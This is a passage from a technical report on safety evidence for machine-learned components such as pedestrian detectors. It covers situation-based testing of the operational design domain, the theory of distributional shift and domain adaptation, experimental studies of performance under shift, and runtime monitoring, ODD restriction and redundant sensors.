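So few of the 24,650 cases involve fog at dawn or dusk that even a complete failure in those conditions would barely change the pooled recall. The pooled figure looks very precise because of the large sample, but it doesn't show how well the system performs in that fog.

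The overall estimate for persons is 0.653, the same as the pooled figure, because the weights come from the same dataset, so the method only widens the margin of uncertainty. The weighting would matter if the makers replaced the dataset's proportions with those of their city. In a hypothetical city where half of all pedestrians appear on clear days and half on rainy nights, the estimate would be about 0.62.

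The estimates in the last two rows come entirely from the prior. The detector missed the only truck it met on a foggy night, yet the estimate is 0.333, and with a prior of 0.9 it would be 0.6. With no attempts, the formula returns the prior unchanged, so an untested situation gets an estimate twice as high as fog at dawn or dusk, where the detector missed 17 of 22 people. The uncertainty of 1 shows that no evidence supports the estimate for the untested situation. *CUBICS* presents this as a strength of the method, but it is one only for readers who see both numbers. A safety argument that included only the estimates would present a guess as a test result.

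With many attributes, most rows would look like the last one. If the 24,650 labelled persons were spread over 1,048,576 situations, at least 97% of the situations would be empty. Herd, Kelly and Trapp acknowledge that the number of situations grows as attributes are added, and suggest grouping situations in a hierarchy.

Their reading of the 22 cases is questionable. They call for a better model where recall is clearly too low, and for more testing where recall "appears adequate" but uncertainty is high. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group. But the binomial interval for 5 successes in 22 trials ends at about 0.45, well below the pooled recall of 0.653. If the true recall in fog were that high, the chance of finding five or fewer of the 22 people would be less than one in ten thousand. The data are limited, but they already suggest a serious weakness in these conditions.

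That conclusion depends on the 22 cases being independent, and they may not be. Several people can appear in one image, and if most of the 22 stood in the same foggy street, there were effectively only a few trials. *CUBICS* does not give the number of images, which would be quick to count.

Wrong labels can distort the estimate more for a situation with few test cases than for one with many. Suppose someone mistakenly labels 22 clear-day cases, about half a percent of the clear-day total, as fog at dawn. If the detector's recall on those cases matches its overall clear-day recall, the estimate for fog at dawn would rise from 0.25 to about 0.44. Herd, Kelly and Trapp also found that a little misplaced evidence visibly inflates the estimate for a situation with few data. They add that uncertainty increases as more evidence is misplaced, but by the formula for subjective opinions it would fall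 here, from 0.083 to 0.043, making the evidence look stronger.

### Whether the written domain is the right one

All of these methods divide the world by attributes that people find meaningful. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that this can give engineers false confidence, because a neural network works on arrays of numbers and the conditions in which it performs well may not match the human categories in the ODD. Their examples are a detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus, and the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated driving system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They argue that adding detail to the ODD or collecting more data would close a few gaps, at a cost that may be out of proportion to the benefit.

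Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that conditions which are hard for people, such as fog and rain, are also the hard ones for a network. The results in *CUBICS* offer some support for this warning. Subtracting the clear-day cases from the pooled ones leaves 13,343 people found out of 20,408, a recall of 0.654, and the detector did no better on clear days. Rain at night and fog at dawn did lower its recall, so the categories have some use, but these two conditions account for few of its 8,549 misses, most of which must have other causes.

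However, people may still be able to name the missing causes. Herd, Kelly and Trapp mention distance, occlusion and dark clothing at night, none of which was an attribute in their table. The construction worker's clothes, the likely reason that SMIRK's filter rejected him, are also easy to describe. In such cases the makers can add an attribute and continue with the same four steps. The objection is strongest when the cause cannot be described in words. Stefani and colleagues accept that a version of it applies to their own method. Two inputs that differ in meaning can end up close together inside a network, and two similar ones can end up far apart, so covering every combination of inputs does not guarantee that the tests cover the network's internal states evenly.

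Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers still design the component from a human-written domain, but then examine the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works. The gaps between the two domains would guide the safety analysis and the design of monitors. Engineers would retrain the model only if a gap were dangerous and they had no better way to deal with it.

They describe no procedure for the interrogation, report no experiment, and say they are unsure how feasible it would be. Somebody would have to translate the model's internal representation into conditions that a safety engineer can use. Sahu and Carlan's stop-sign test based on neuron activity shows how hard that is. It exposed a gap in the component but did not identify a kind of road or weather in which a car would encounter that gap.

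A learned domain also cannot replace a written one for the car's operator, who has to know whether the car may drive tonight and can check conditions such as "night" and "rain". *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) instead calculates the ODD's limits from recorded data. It excludes neural networks for this because such a network would need training, a safety argument and an ODD of its own.

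Ryan and McDermid note that retraining a model to close one gap may change its domain elsewhere, and the safety measures built around the old domain would then have to change too.

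## Why robustness to distributional shift is hard to test

Many safety arguments require an ML component to be robust to distributional shift, meaning that it should keep working when the inputs in use differ from those in its training and test data. Dividing an ODD into situations makes part of this requirement testable, but only for differences that somebody has already identified.

### Three types of shift

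A distribution gives the probability P(x, y) that an input x occurs together with a correct answer y. For the pedestrian detector, x could be a small window cut from the camera image, and y could be "person" or "no person". There are two ways to split this probability into factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of the answer y for a given input x, and P(x | y) is the probability of the input x among inputs whose answer is y. Researchers name types of shift by which factor changes:

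| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), how often each input occurs | The correct answer for a given input | Winter brings more dark images |
| Label shift | P(y), how often each answer is correct | What inputs with a given answer look like | A festival puts more people on the streets |
| Concept shift | The correct answer for a given input | Often P(x) | The makers decide to count people on scooters as pedestrians |

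Label shift leaves recall unchanged but can greatly reduce precision, the share of detections that are correct. Suppose the detector marks 99% of the windows that contain a person and 1% of those that do not. If one window in ten contains a person, about 92% of its detections are correct. On a quiet road where one window in a hundred contains a person, only half of its detections are correct.

Concept shift is easy to overlook because the images look the same as before, so detecting it requires new labels. One cause can also produce several types of shift at once. Freezing drizzle makes blurred images more common, and it may also change what a blurred shape is likely to be. A grey smear beside the road that was almost always a bush in autumn may now be a woman in a winter coat.

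### A changed mix and a new situation

Testers also need to know whether a shift only changes the mix of situations they have sampled or brings in a situation they have never sampled. In an invented example, the pedestrian detector has a recall of 0.99 in clear weather and 0.80 in fog. If 5% of pedestrians appear in fog, the total recall is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.9805

If the car moves to a valley where 30% of pedestrians appear in fog, it is

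0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.933

The makers can calculate the new figure without another test if they know the share of fog and if fog in the valley affects the detector in the same way as fog in the test. However, the new estimate is less certain. If the test included 1,000 pedestrians, 50 of them in fog, the standard error of the total (the likely error from sampling) is about 0.4 percentage points at 5% fog. At 30% fog it rises to about 1.7 points, most of which comes from having tested only 50 pedestrians in fog.

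Now suppose that 2% of pedestrians appear in a situation that nobody has sampled, such as freezing drizzle, and the rest appear in the original mix with 5% fog. If r is the unknown recall in the new situation, the total is

0.98 × 0.9805 + 0.02 × r

The detector's total recall could be anywhere from 0.961 (if r is 0) to 0.981 (if r is 1). Testing on ten million more images of clear weather and fog would make the 0.9805 figure more precise, but it would not narrow the range due to r. If the requirement is a total recall of 0.97, the detector meets it when r is above about 0.46, and no existing test shows whether it is.

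If the target is to miss at most one pedestrian in a thousand, a range of two percentage points is twenty times the allowed miss rate. The 2% was also chosen only for the example. In a real project, someone would have to estimate how often the car meets situations that nobody has thought of.

### The missing premise

The same problem arises with any numbers:

1. A test draws inputs from some distribution, and its results are evidence about the component's error rate under that distribution.
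2. A requirement of robustness to shift concerns the error rate under other distributions.
3. Unless something restricts how the other distributions differ, a component with the same test results could have any error rate under them.
4. The test therefore supports the requirement only together with an assumption that links the tested distribution to the others.

Testing on deliberately shifted data provides evidence only about the kinds of shift tested. For example, a set of fog images is a sample from another distribution, so good results on it are evidence about fog of that kind.

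Applying any test result to the future requires an assumption, even when the result is an ordinary failure rate. For a failure rate, engineers can support that assumption by collecting test inputs where the system will be used. If a requirement refers only to "distributional shift", they have no particular place to collect them.

Step 3 describes the worst case, and real detectors do not fail at random whenever conditions change. Engineers who have seen ten earlier detectors cope with new cities have some reason to expect the eleventh to cope too. That expectation is a linking assumption, and they can state it in the safety argument and cite the ten cases, so that a reviewer can ask how similar the detectors and cities were.

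Some robustness requirements are fully testable because they tightly restrict the other distributions the system must handle. If the detector only has to cope with any mix of clear weather and fog, the worst mix is constant fog, with a recall of 0.80. A detector that meets its limit in each situation separately meets it in every mix. The National Academies call for public benchmarks of roughly this form. Each would divide a task into scenarios, state how severe the harm in each could be, and require acceptable risk across a range of scenario probabilities.

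### Assumptions that link a test to use

Domain adaptation is the study of how to train a model on data from one distribution, the source, for use on another, the target. Its theory shows what several linking assumptions yield. For a safety argument, the source is the test data and the target is the operational context:

| Assumption | What it yields | How far engineers can test it |
|---|---|---|
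| The correct answer for a given input stays the same | An estimate of the error in use by reweighting, if the inputs also overlap | Only with labelled inputs from use |
| Inputs in use are of kinds that the test data contain, except for a share q | The error in use is at most the reweighted error plus q | Unlabelled inputs from use can show q, if engineers can recognise a new kind |
| The two distributions are at most a certain distance apart | A limit on the error that rises with the distance | Unlabelled inputs can show some distances, but not a change in the correct answers |

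*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs that leaves the correct label for each input unchanged, and notes that this suggests reweighting the labelled source data. The assumption that labels stay the same is awkward to check, because the makers of the pedestrian detector would have to label images from the city and compare the labels with those of similar older images. With those new labels, they could measure the miss rate in the city directly and would hardly need the assumption.

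Reweighting also needs the source and target data to overlap. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* divides how often inputs from a region occur in the source by how often they occur in the target, and uses the lowest such ratio across regions. If that ratio stays well above zero, adaptation should be achievable under covariate shift. The ratio for fog is one-sixth if fog makes up 5% of the source and 30% of the target, but the ratio for freezing drizzle is zero if it occurs in the target and was never sampled in the source.

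Overlap is the easiest of the three to examine because unlabelled images take little effort to collect. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen images from the city is of a new kind, the zero-failure bound puts q below one in a thousand. But two photographs almost never match pixel by pixel, so somebody has to decide which features make an image "new". If they leave out ice on the glass, the estimate of q is too low.

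The third assumption needs a measure of distance. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides, writes out a classic bound that uses it. For a given component, and leaving out the terms for learning from a limited sample, it becomes

target error ≤ source error + change in the correct answers + total variation distance

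When fog increases from 5% to 30%, the distance is 0.25 and the source error is 0.0195, so the bound allows a miss rate of about 0.27, four times the actual 0.067. With 2% freezing drizzle, the distance is at most 0.02 and the bound allows a miss rate of 0.0395, almost the same as the worst case calculated earlier. The bound is useful for a small, completely unknown change but very loose for a large change that engineers understand.

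In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measure shift with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For a model trained in the ordinary way, they bound the extra loss on the target distribution by a constant times this distance, plus other terms. The constant limits how quickly the loss can change as the input changes. They also give an example in which the loss grows in proportion to the distance, so no general bound can improve on proportional growth.

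Some training methods are designed to protect a model against every distribution within a chosen radius of the training data. Li and colleagues point out that a small radius may leave out the distribution met in use, while a large one makes the model more conservative. The National Academies warn that a single robust model may be so conservative that it performs poorly. A safety argument that relies on such a method assumes that conditions in the city will stay within the chosen radius, and the training data alone cannot support that assumption.

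It is also difficult to measure the distance between the test data and the data the system will meet in operation. The sampling error of the usual estimate can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples and d the number of dimensions. At that rate, halving the error in ten dimensions would take about a thousand times as much data. Even an accurate estimate may not be enough, because a thin film of ice may change the pixels less than dusk does and still hide a pedestrian. A small distance between images is therefore reassuring only if the model's error can't change much over that distance.

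### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, considered a learner that has labelled data from the source but only unlabelled data from the target. They asked which assumptions are enough for it to succeed. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates two of their theorems, both of which take covariate shift for granted:

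- It is not enough to add that some model available to the learner would have a small error on the source and target together.
- It is not enough to add that the source and target look nearly alike to the available models. (Formally, any two of these models disagree about equally often in both.)

In each case, there are problems on which the learner's error on the target distribution exceeds one half with high probability, which is no better than tossing a coin.

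Two hypothetical worlds illustrate the theorem about a good common model. They have the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target images, but the correct answer for each target image differs between them. The learner gets identical data in both worlds and produces the same model, so any target image the model gets right in one world, it gets wrong in the other. A good model exists in each world, but the data don't show which one to choose.

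A street of houses illustrates the theorem about similar distributions. Every odd-numbered house is occupied and every even-numbered house is empty, and the only available models predict "occupied" above or below some house number. No cut-off separates the odd houses from the even ones, so the two groups are similar with respect to these models. Each house belongs to only one group, so its correct label never changes. A learner given labels only for the odd houses will predict "occupied" everywhere and be wrong about every even one.

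With both additional assumptions, there is a guarantee. A bound from Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, has the form

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The divergence measures how well the available models can distinguish the two distributions, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single one of these models can achieve on both. Engineers can estimate the source error from labelled test data and the divergence from unlabelled images. But they need labels from the target to estimate λ, so they cannot confirm the guarantee with the data the learner has.

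The theorems are about learning, but the two-worlds reasoning also applies to testing. The test report would be the same in both worlds, even if the component worked well in one and failed in the other. The theorems don't show that typical shifts are this adversarial, and they don't apply once someone has labelled data from the target. A few hundred labelled images from the city would give the makers an ordinary estimate of the component's performance there, but not in the next city.

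*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) found that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of samples needed grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of these samples can be unlabelled ones from the target. This is a reason to record plenty of unlabelled video in the city before deciding what to label.

A safety argument might cite a training method that makes the component's internal features look the same in the source domain, where its training labels come from, and the target domain, where it will be used. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes et al., 2019) gives a counterexample in which the features match and the source error is small, but the model still fails in the target domain. The method can give images of people in one domain the same features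 as images of bushes in the other. Matching features are therefore not evidence that the component will give correct answers in the target domain.

### How much performance falls in experiments

In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) measured how distributional shift affects trajectory predictors, which forecast where road users will go in the next few seconds. They split about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, in four different ways, each time using 15% of the scenes as the test set. One split was random, and the other three held out scenes with some unusual property. They trained four predictors and a simple baseline, which sees only the car's own past movement, once on each split.

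The table shows how the average error on the test set differed from the error on validation scenes resembling the training data. The position error is the distance between the road user's actual final position and the closest of six predictions. A collision means a predicted path comes within 0.25 m of another road user's actual path.

| Scenes in the test set | Final position error | Collision rate |
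|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Most background road users, removed for the test | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Highest safety relevance | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Distinct road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

A random test set would have shown almost no problem. The choice of measure also matters. Removing background road users made the predicted positions less accurate but reduced collisions, probably partly because there were fewer road users left to collide with.

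The increases may reflect the scenes' difficulty as well as their unfamiliarity, since the most safety-relevant scenes may be hard for any predictor, including one trained on many like them. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a predictor on a random selection of scenes and test it on the same safety-relevant scenes, leaving out any it had already seen. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the increases on the held-out road layouts. These layouts were simpler, mostly long straight roads, and the baseline's position error fell by 4.6% on them, while the four full predictors' errors rose by an average of 17.4%.

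Navarro and colleagues attribute all the differences to the shifts, but they trained each model only once per division, so they cannot rule out chance differences between training runs. Even with the random test set, one predictor's collision rate changed by 7%. A safety argument must also include the error under the shift, because the percentage increase alone can mislead. The collision rate of AutoBot, the smallest of the four predictors, rose by 45% on the safety-relevant scenes to 3.2%, still less than half that of any other full predictor.

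*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) finds larger drops in the performance of robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. It extends LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which several policies succeed almost every time. The new version has 22 static shifts, which are in place before the robot starts, and 20 runtime shifts, such as moving an object while the robot reaches for it. It evaluates 17 policies on eight tasks.

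Without shifts, the policies succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of attempts. Static shifts reduced their average success by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points, and runtime shifts reduced it by 16.7 to 32.5. Success without shifts gave some indication of robustness, since the two weakest policies were also the weakest under both kinds of shift. But it was almost no help in predicting the robustness of the best policies, five of which scored between 97.1% and 98.5% without shifts but averaged anywhere from 55.9% to 71.2% under static shifts.

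The researchers also combined shifts. A policy called π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of attempts with one static shift and 92.5% with another. If combining them caused no failures beyond those each caused alone, the success rate would be at least 62.5%, but the measured rate was 12.5%.

That result should be treated with some caution, because the combined shifts may have made seven of the eight tasks impossible for any policy. All five policies scored between 9.2% and 12.9% on this combination and two similar ones, which is close to one in eight. Reviewers checked that a robot could still complete 1,648 shifted tasks, but they probably didn't check the combinations, since 40 tasks with 42 single shifts already make 1,680 pairs. Under two other pairs of shifts, π0.5 had success rates of 22.9% and 17.5%, although the researchers report that it did well with each shift alone.

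*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer for medical summaries written by a language model. One part of it marks sentences in the patient's record that seem important but are missing from the summary. Bedi and colleagues set its thresholds on labelled documents so that, with 95% confidence, the expected share of real omissions left unmarked is at most 15%. This guarantee assumes that the labelled documents and those in use come from the same population. Under shift, the guarantee no longer holds, though the expected share may still be within the 15% limit.

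Bedi and colleagues used each of five datasets' thresholds on the other four, for a total of 20 transfers. The share of unmarked omissions stayed at or below 15% in 19 of them and was 15.5% in the other. They attribute this to a safety margin, because the datasets had shares of only 2.1% to 10.3% with their own thresholds. In eight transfers the share was higher than with the dataset's own threshold, twice by 5.2 percentage points. An increase of that size would have taken a system that started just below 15% over that level.

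Changing the document length caused a clearer failure. The layer also marks unsupported statements in the summary, and the share of documents with an unsupported statement left unmarked was again limited to 15%. When the researchers set the threshold on short discharge documents and applied it to long ones, the share was 17.5%.

The study also contains an example of concept shift. Its thresholds depend on a language model's labels, and two clinicians relabelled a small sample. In 15 doctor-patient conversations, the share of unmarked omissions was 3.3% by the model's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by the other's. The clinicians judged the same documents but had different standards for what counts as an important omission. The figures are imprecise because there were so few documents, but they show that a limit can hold under one person's definition of an error and fail under another's.

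Bedi and colleagues recommend choosing new thresholds in each new setting. By the same zero-failure calculation, this requires at least 19 labelled documents, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 0.05.

### Artificial, simulated and natural shift

Natural examples of a shift can be hard to collect. Ashmore and colleagues note that developers add artificial samples when real ones are unavailable or too costly, slow or dangerous to obtain. How much these samples reveal about natural shift depends on how developers make them.

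Artificial corruption, such as drawing fog over a clear photograph, leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. If the detector finds a woman in the original but not in the altered image, the alteration caused the miss. If it finds her in both, it may still fail in real fog because headlights are on, the road is wet, or people dress and walk differently. The National Academies write that simple image perturbations often cannot describe real shifts such as a change in the weather. They see promise in generative models that learn realistic alterations from data, but the resulting evidence would hold only under specific assumptions about the environment.

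Developers can check artificial fog against real fog if they have some data from real fog. If artificial fog lowers recall from 0.99 to 0.82 and real fog lowers it to 0.80, they have a reason to trust the method for thicker fog of the same kind, but a much weaker reason to trust artificial ice.

Simulation can change the headlights, the road and people's behaviour together, and it can produce dangerous scenes safely, but its results depend on how the simulator models the world. Navarro and colleagues point out that when researchers simulate hostile road users to test a trajectory predictor, a fall in performance may reflect implausible movements rather than a real weakness in the predictor. Simulation can also make a system look more robust than it is. The simulations used for SMIRK included only eight human figures, so good results there are little evidence that it can handle the variety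 of people on a real street.

Testing at a held-out site, such as a city or hospital that supplied no training data, exposes the component to natural shift, with all its changes at once. Good results show that the component works at that site. To make a claim about the next site, engineers have to count each site as one trial, however many images it supplies. If five randomly chosen sites all pass, engineers can use the zero-failure calculation to claim only that fewer than 45% of all such sites would fail, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 5%, they need 59 sites that all pass. Developers also tend to choose sites that are willing to share data, and those may resemble each other.

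A held-out part of a single dataset, as in the study by Navarro and colleagues, contains real scenes recorded with the same sensors and labelled by the same rules as the rest of the data. This makes the cause of a drop in performance easier to find, but it does not test the effect of a change in equipment. Navarro and colleagues also note that trajectory datasets for driving generally do not record the weather or time of day, so researchers cannot split the scenes by those conditions.

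### Replacing the requirement with named shifts

An engineer might replace "robust to distributional shift" with a list of requirements, such as a recall of at least 0.95 in fog with visibility down to 100 m, in rain up to 10 mm an hour, and with the camera turned by up to two degrees. Shahbeigi and colleagues attached measurable limits of this kind to each part of an ODD. Each entry has a test that the detector can fail, which makes the list much better evidence than the original phrase.

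The names of shifts have to be precise, because an entry such as "camera moved" would cover two very different results. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, one policy succeeded in 6.3% of attempts when the camera had moved before the task started, but in 60.8% when it moved during the task. The order was reversed for the receiver, the place where the robot had to put an object, with 56.7% success when it moved before the start and 29.2% when it moved during the task.

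A list of shifts also leaves out combinations unless its author adds them. The 42 shifts in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* form 861 pairs and 11,480 triples. Performance falls steeply under some combinations, which suggests that testing shifts one at a time is not enough.

Developers can also train for the named shifts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* gave π0.5 further training on five kinds of shift, with ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, and then tested it on other tasks under the same kinds of shift. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. It rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with obstacles in the robot's path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with camera changes. A safety argument can claim the improvement for obstacles, but the training has made obstacles a familiar condition, so the result is no longer evidence of how the policy copes with unfamiliar ones.

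The main loss is the original requirement's coverage of shifts that nobody had thought of. The National Academies observe that it is hard to anticipate how novelty can enter a system's surroundings. The list above omits freezing drizzle, for example, and if the list simply replaces the original requirement, nothing in the safety argument covers unlisted conditions.

The makers can keep both parts by adding a separate claim about how often the car meets conditions outside the list. They can then apply the formula that Kläs and colleagues use for operation outside the intended scope, counting every pedestrian in an unlisted condition as missed. For a target of one missed pedestrian in a thousand, fewer than one encounter in a thousand could happen in unlisted conditions, even if the detector never missed anyone in a listed one. The share can be larger only if the car can recognise enough of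 the unlisted conditions and respond safely.

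## Restriction, monitoring and field data where tests are missing

The makers of the pedestrian detector have no images of freezing drizzle and may not get any before the car goes on sale. They could exclude freezing drizzle from the ODD, use a monitor to detect it and alert the driver to take over, add other sensors, or watch the cars in use and respond to what happens. Any of these would make the missing test less important, but the safety argument would then rest on a new claim that needs its own evidence.

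### Restricting the ODD

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed and released its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The system works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. In one simplified example, engineers calculate the maximum acceptable rate of badly timed lane changes for a car that changes lanes automatically. That rate appears unachievable with the planned sensors, so the engineers advise dropping the feature, which would remove the need to test it.

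A restriction on the car's own actions is easy to enforce because the software controls them. A restriction on the surroundings works only if the car or its driver can tell when it applies:

| Restriction | How the car could recognise the limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At most 60 km/h | Wheel speed | Small measurement errors |
| Only on motorways | Satellite position and a map | The map may be out of date |
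| Only by day | Clock and date | A storm can make noon as dark as dusk |
| No fog | Camera or visibility sensor | Somebody must test whether it recognises thin fog |
| No ice on the glass | No direct measurement | Temperature and moisture are only a rough guide |
| No clothing unlike that in the training images | None | The car would have to find the person first |

Torens (2025) gives operating hours of 10 am to 2 pm as an example of a limit for an AI component in an aircraft. A clock can enforce this limit reliably but does not measure light.

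Some operating limits are stated but not monitored. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the ODD for a runway detector requires the aircraft to be on a normal approach path in clear daylight, without fog or rain. The ODD monitor checks only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the data recorded with the images does not include the weather. When the researchers added artificial fog to the images, the recorded positions stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect the fog.

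The makers of the pedestrian detector can sometimes choose a broader restriction based on conditions the car can measure. Instead of "no ice on the glass", they could rule out automated driving whenever the air is below 3 °C and the windscreen is wet. That would exclude most freezing drizzle along with many harmless winter days, and they would still have to show that ice doesn't form on the glass in warmer air. If the detector fails under conditions that nobody can describe, as Ryan and McDermid fear, the makers can't write a restriction for those conditions into the ODD.

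Restrictions also make a system less useful, so engineers look for narrow ones. Werling and colleagues simulate a car in a traffic jam that meets a vehicle sticking out of the next lane. The estimated injury rate in this scenario alone was about ten times the limit for all scenarios combined. Lowering the system's 60 km/h speed limit would have made it unavailable too often. Data from customers' cars showed that vehicles stuck out because the next lane was congested, so the engineers instead limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it.

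### The premises of a monitoring argument

A safety argument that relies on a runtime monitor has three premises:

1. The monitor detects that the car has left the conditions for which engineers judged the component safe.
2. It does so early enough for the car to react.
3. The car can then reach a safe state without relying on the component.

Small weaknesses in the monitor's detection, its timing and the fallback add up. In an invented example, the monitor detects 90% of departures from the tested conditions, 90% of those detections come in time, and the fallback works in 90% of the cases detected in time. The car then handles 0.9³ = 73% of departures safely. If 1% of pedestrian encounters happen outside the tested conditions, 0.27% of all encounters have no protection. If each of these counts as a miss, the miss rate exceeds a target of one in a thousand, even if the detector never misses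 anyone in tested conditions.

Evidence for the fallback has to come from the conditions that trigger it. In heavy rain, the car that Werling and colleagues describe can slow down, ask the driver to take over, or carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", such as a controlled stop. A successful stop on a dry test track is weak evidence that the car can stop safely on an icy road with its camera frozen over and other cars behind it.

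False alarms make it difficult for a monitor to react in time. Suppose one image in a thousand would lead to a failure, and the monitor flags 90% of these images and 2% of the others. In a million images, it flags 900 dangerous ones and 19,980 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in twenty is justified. At 25 images a second, the car would get a false alarm about every two seconds. Designers can have the monitor wait for ten flagged images in a row, but a car at 60 km/h travels almost 7 m in the 0.4 seconds this takes. Werling and colleagues describe the same trade-off for sensors. The filter that suppresses brief false readings causes most of the delay in detecting an obstacle, but without it the car would too often brake for no reason.

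A warning before the system leaves its operational design domain would help. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes monitors that learn to predict, from a sequence of observations, whether a system is about to do so. Gradual changes, such as nightfall, should be easier to predict than sudden ones, such as a car coming out of a tunnel into low sun.

### Testing whether a monitor recognises the unfamiliar

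*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* sorts monitors by what they examine:

| Monitor | What it compares | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Measurements, such as position, with the written limits | Ice on the glass, if no sensor measures it |
| Out-of-distribution monitor | The input with the training data | An ordinary-looking image on which the detector fails |
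| Out-of-model-scope monitor | The component's internal signals or output with those from correct results | A wrong answer that looks like a correct one inside the network |

Most ODD monitors apply fixed rules, which engineers can verify. Out-of-distribution monitors are usually learned from data, like the component they protect. The detection premise is then that a learned monitor recognises inputs unlike its training data, and nobody has a representative sample of such inputs. The National Academies call for public benchmarks for novelty detection and for recognising when a system has left its operational domain.

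The runway study trained a detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it, with all three monitors in series, on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. It also tested altered copies of those images, using five kinds of corruption (brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise), each at three strengths. That gives 33,180 altered images but only five kinds of unfamiliar condition. As with five held-out test sites, a perfect result would only support a claim that the monitors miss fewer than 45% of kinds of unfamiliar condition, and only if the five were a random sample.

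The study does use two useful measures. Residual hazard is the proportion of dangerous images that the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the proportion of safe images that it rejects. An image counts as dangerous if the detector misses the runway or marks one where there is none. Rejecting a foggy image that the detector would have handled correctly therefore raises availability cost without reducing residual hazard. A safety argument needs both figures because a monitor can do well on one and badly on the other. SMIRK's filter, for example, removed most false detections but also rejected many real pedestrians.

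### Flight tests over an airfield

Engineers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, tested ODD monitoring in flight. Their component looks for people on a landing pad, so that an air taxi can abort its landing. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve flights of an unmanned hexacopter in October 2022, with mannequins in place of people.

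The component's ODD covered altitudes of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. According to the flight plan, five flights kept to these limits and six broke at least one, for instance by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. On the last flight, altitude, speed and angle were within the limits, but three layers of transparent tape on the lens blurred the image.

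A second monitor calculated each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (which stands in for contrast) and amount of edges, and compared them with the training images. A stricter cut-off should improve results on the images the monitor accepts, but it makes the component unavailable more often. A "safety switch" treated the detections as trustworthy only if neither monitor flagged a problem.

The flights produced 6,993 images, and Torens and colleagues labelled a random sample of 587 to measure precision and recall. They conclude that ODD monitoring can support both performance and safety. An earlier conference paper on the approach, *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023), more cautiously concludes that filtering out images from outside the ODD reduces misdetections but cannot safeguard the component. The two conclusions are compatible because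 a monitor can reject images from 80 m, where a person covers very few pixels, while the detector still misses somebody at 40 m.

The tests are useful evidence for limits that an aircraft can measure, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions, because the team chose every departure from the ODD in advance. All the flights were over one airfield, with the mannequins in two arrangements, so the 587 images amount to far fewer independent trials. The image monitor also uses averages over the whole picture, which hardly change when one small figure wears unusual clothes.

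The team set the limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. To justify them in a safety argument, engineers would need miss rates on both sides of each limit, for example at 45 m and 55 m.

### Redundant sensors and shared failures

Engineers can also reduce testing by giving several sensors the same job. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car uses a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect pedestrians, and brakes if at least two of them report one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians.

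Werling and colleagues estimate each miss rate as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if two or three sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the probability of this is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to get the same estimate by testing the braking function as a whole. The two-out-of-three design therefore cuts the data needed by a factor of about 100.

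This figure comes from a calculation with made-up test results, and Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, on the grounds that the sensors work on different principles. A small amount of dependence removes most of the saving. Suppose each sensor misses two pedestrians in a thousand, so that independent sensors would fail together in about 1.2 of 100,000 encounters. Now suppose half of each sensor's misses happen in freezing drizzle, which accounts for 1% of encounters:

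- In drizzle, each sensor misses 10% of pedestrians.
- The chance that at least two sensors miss the same person in drizzle is 2.8%, even if they fail independently of each other there.
- Over all encounters, the failure rate is about 28 in 100,000, more than twenty times the first figure.

A test of 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal the problem, because three times out of four it would contain no joint failure.

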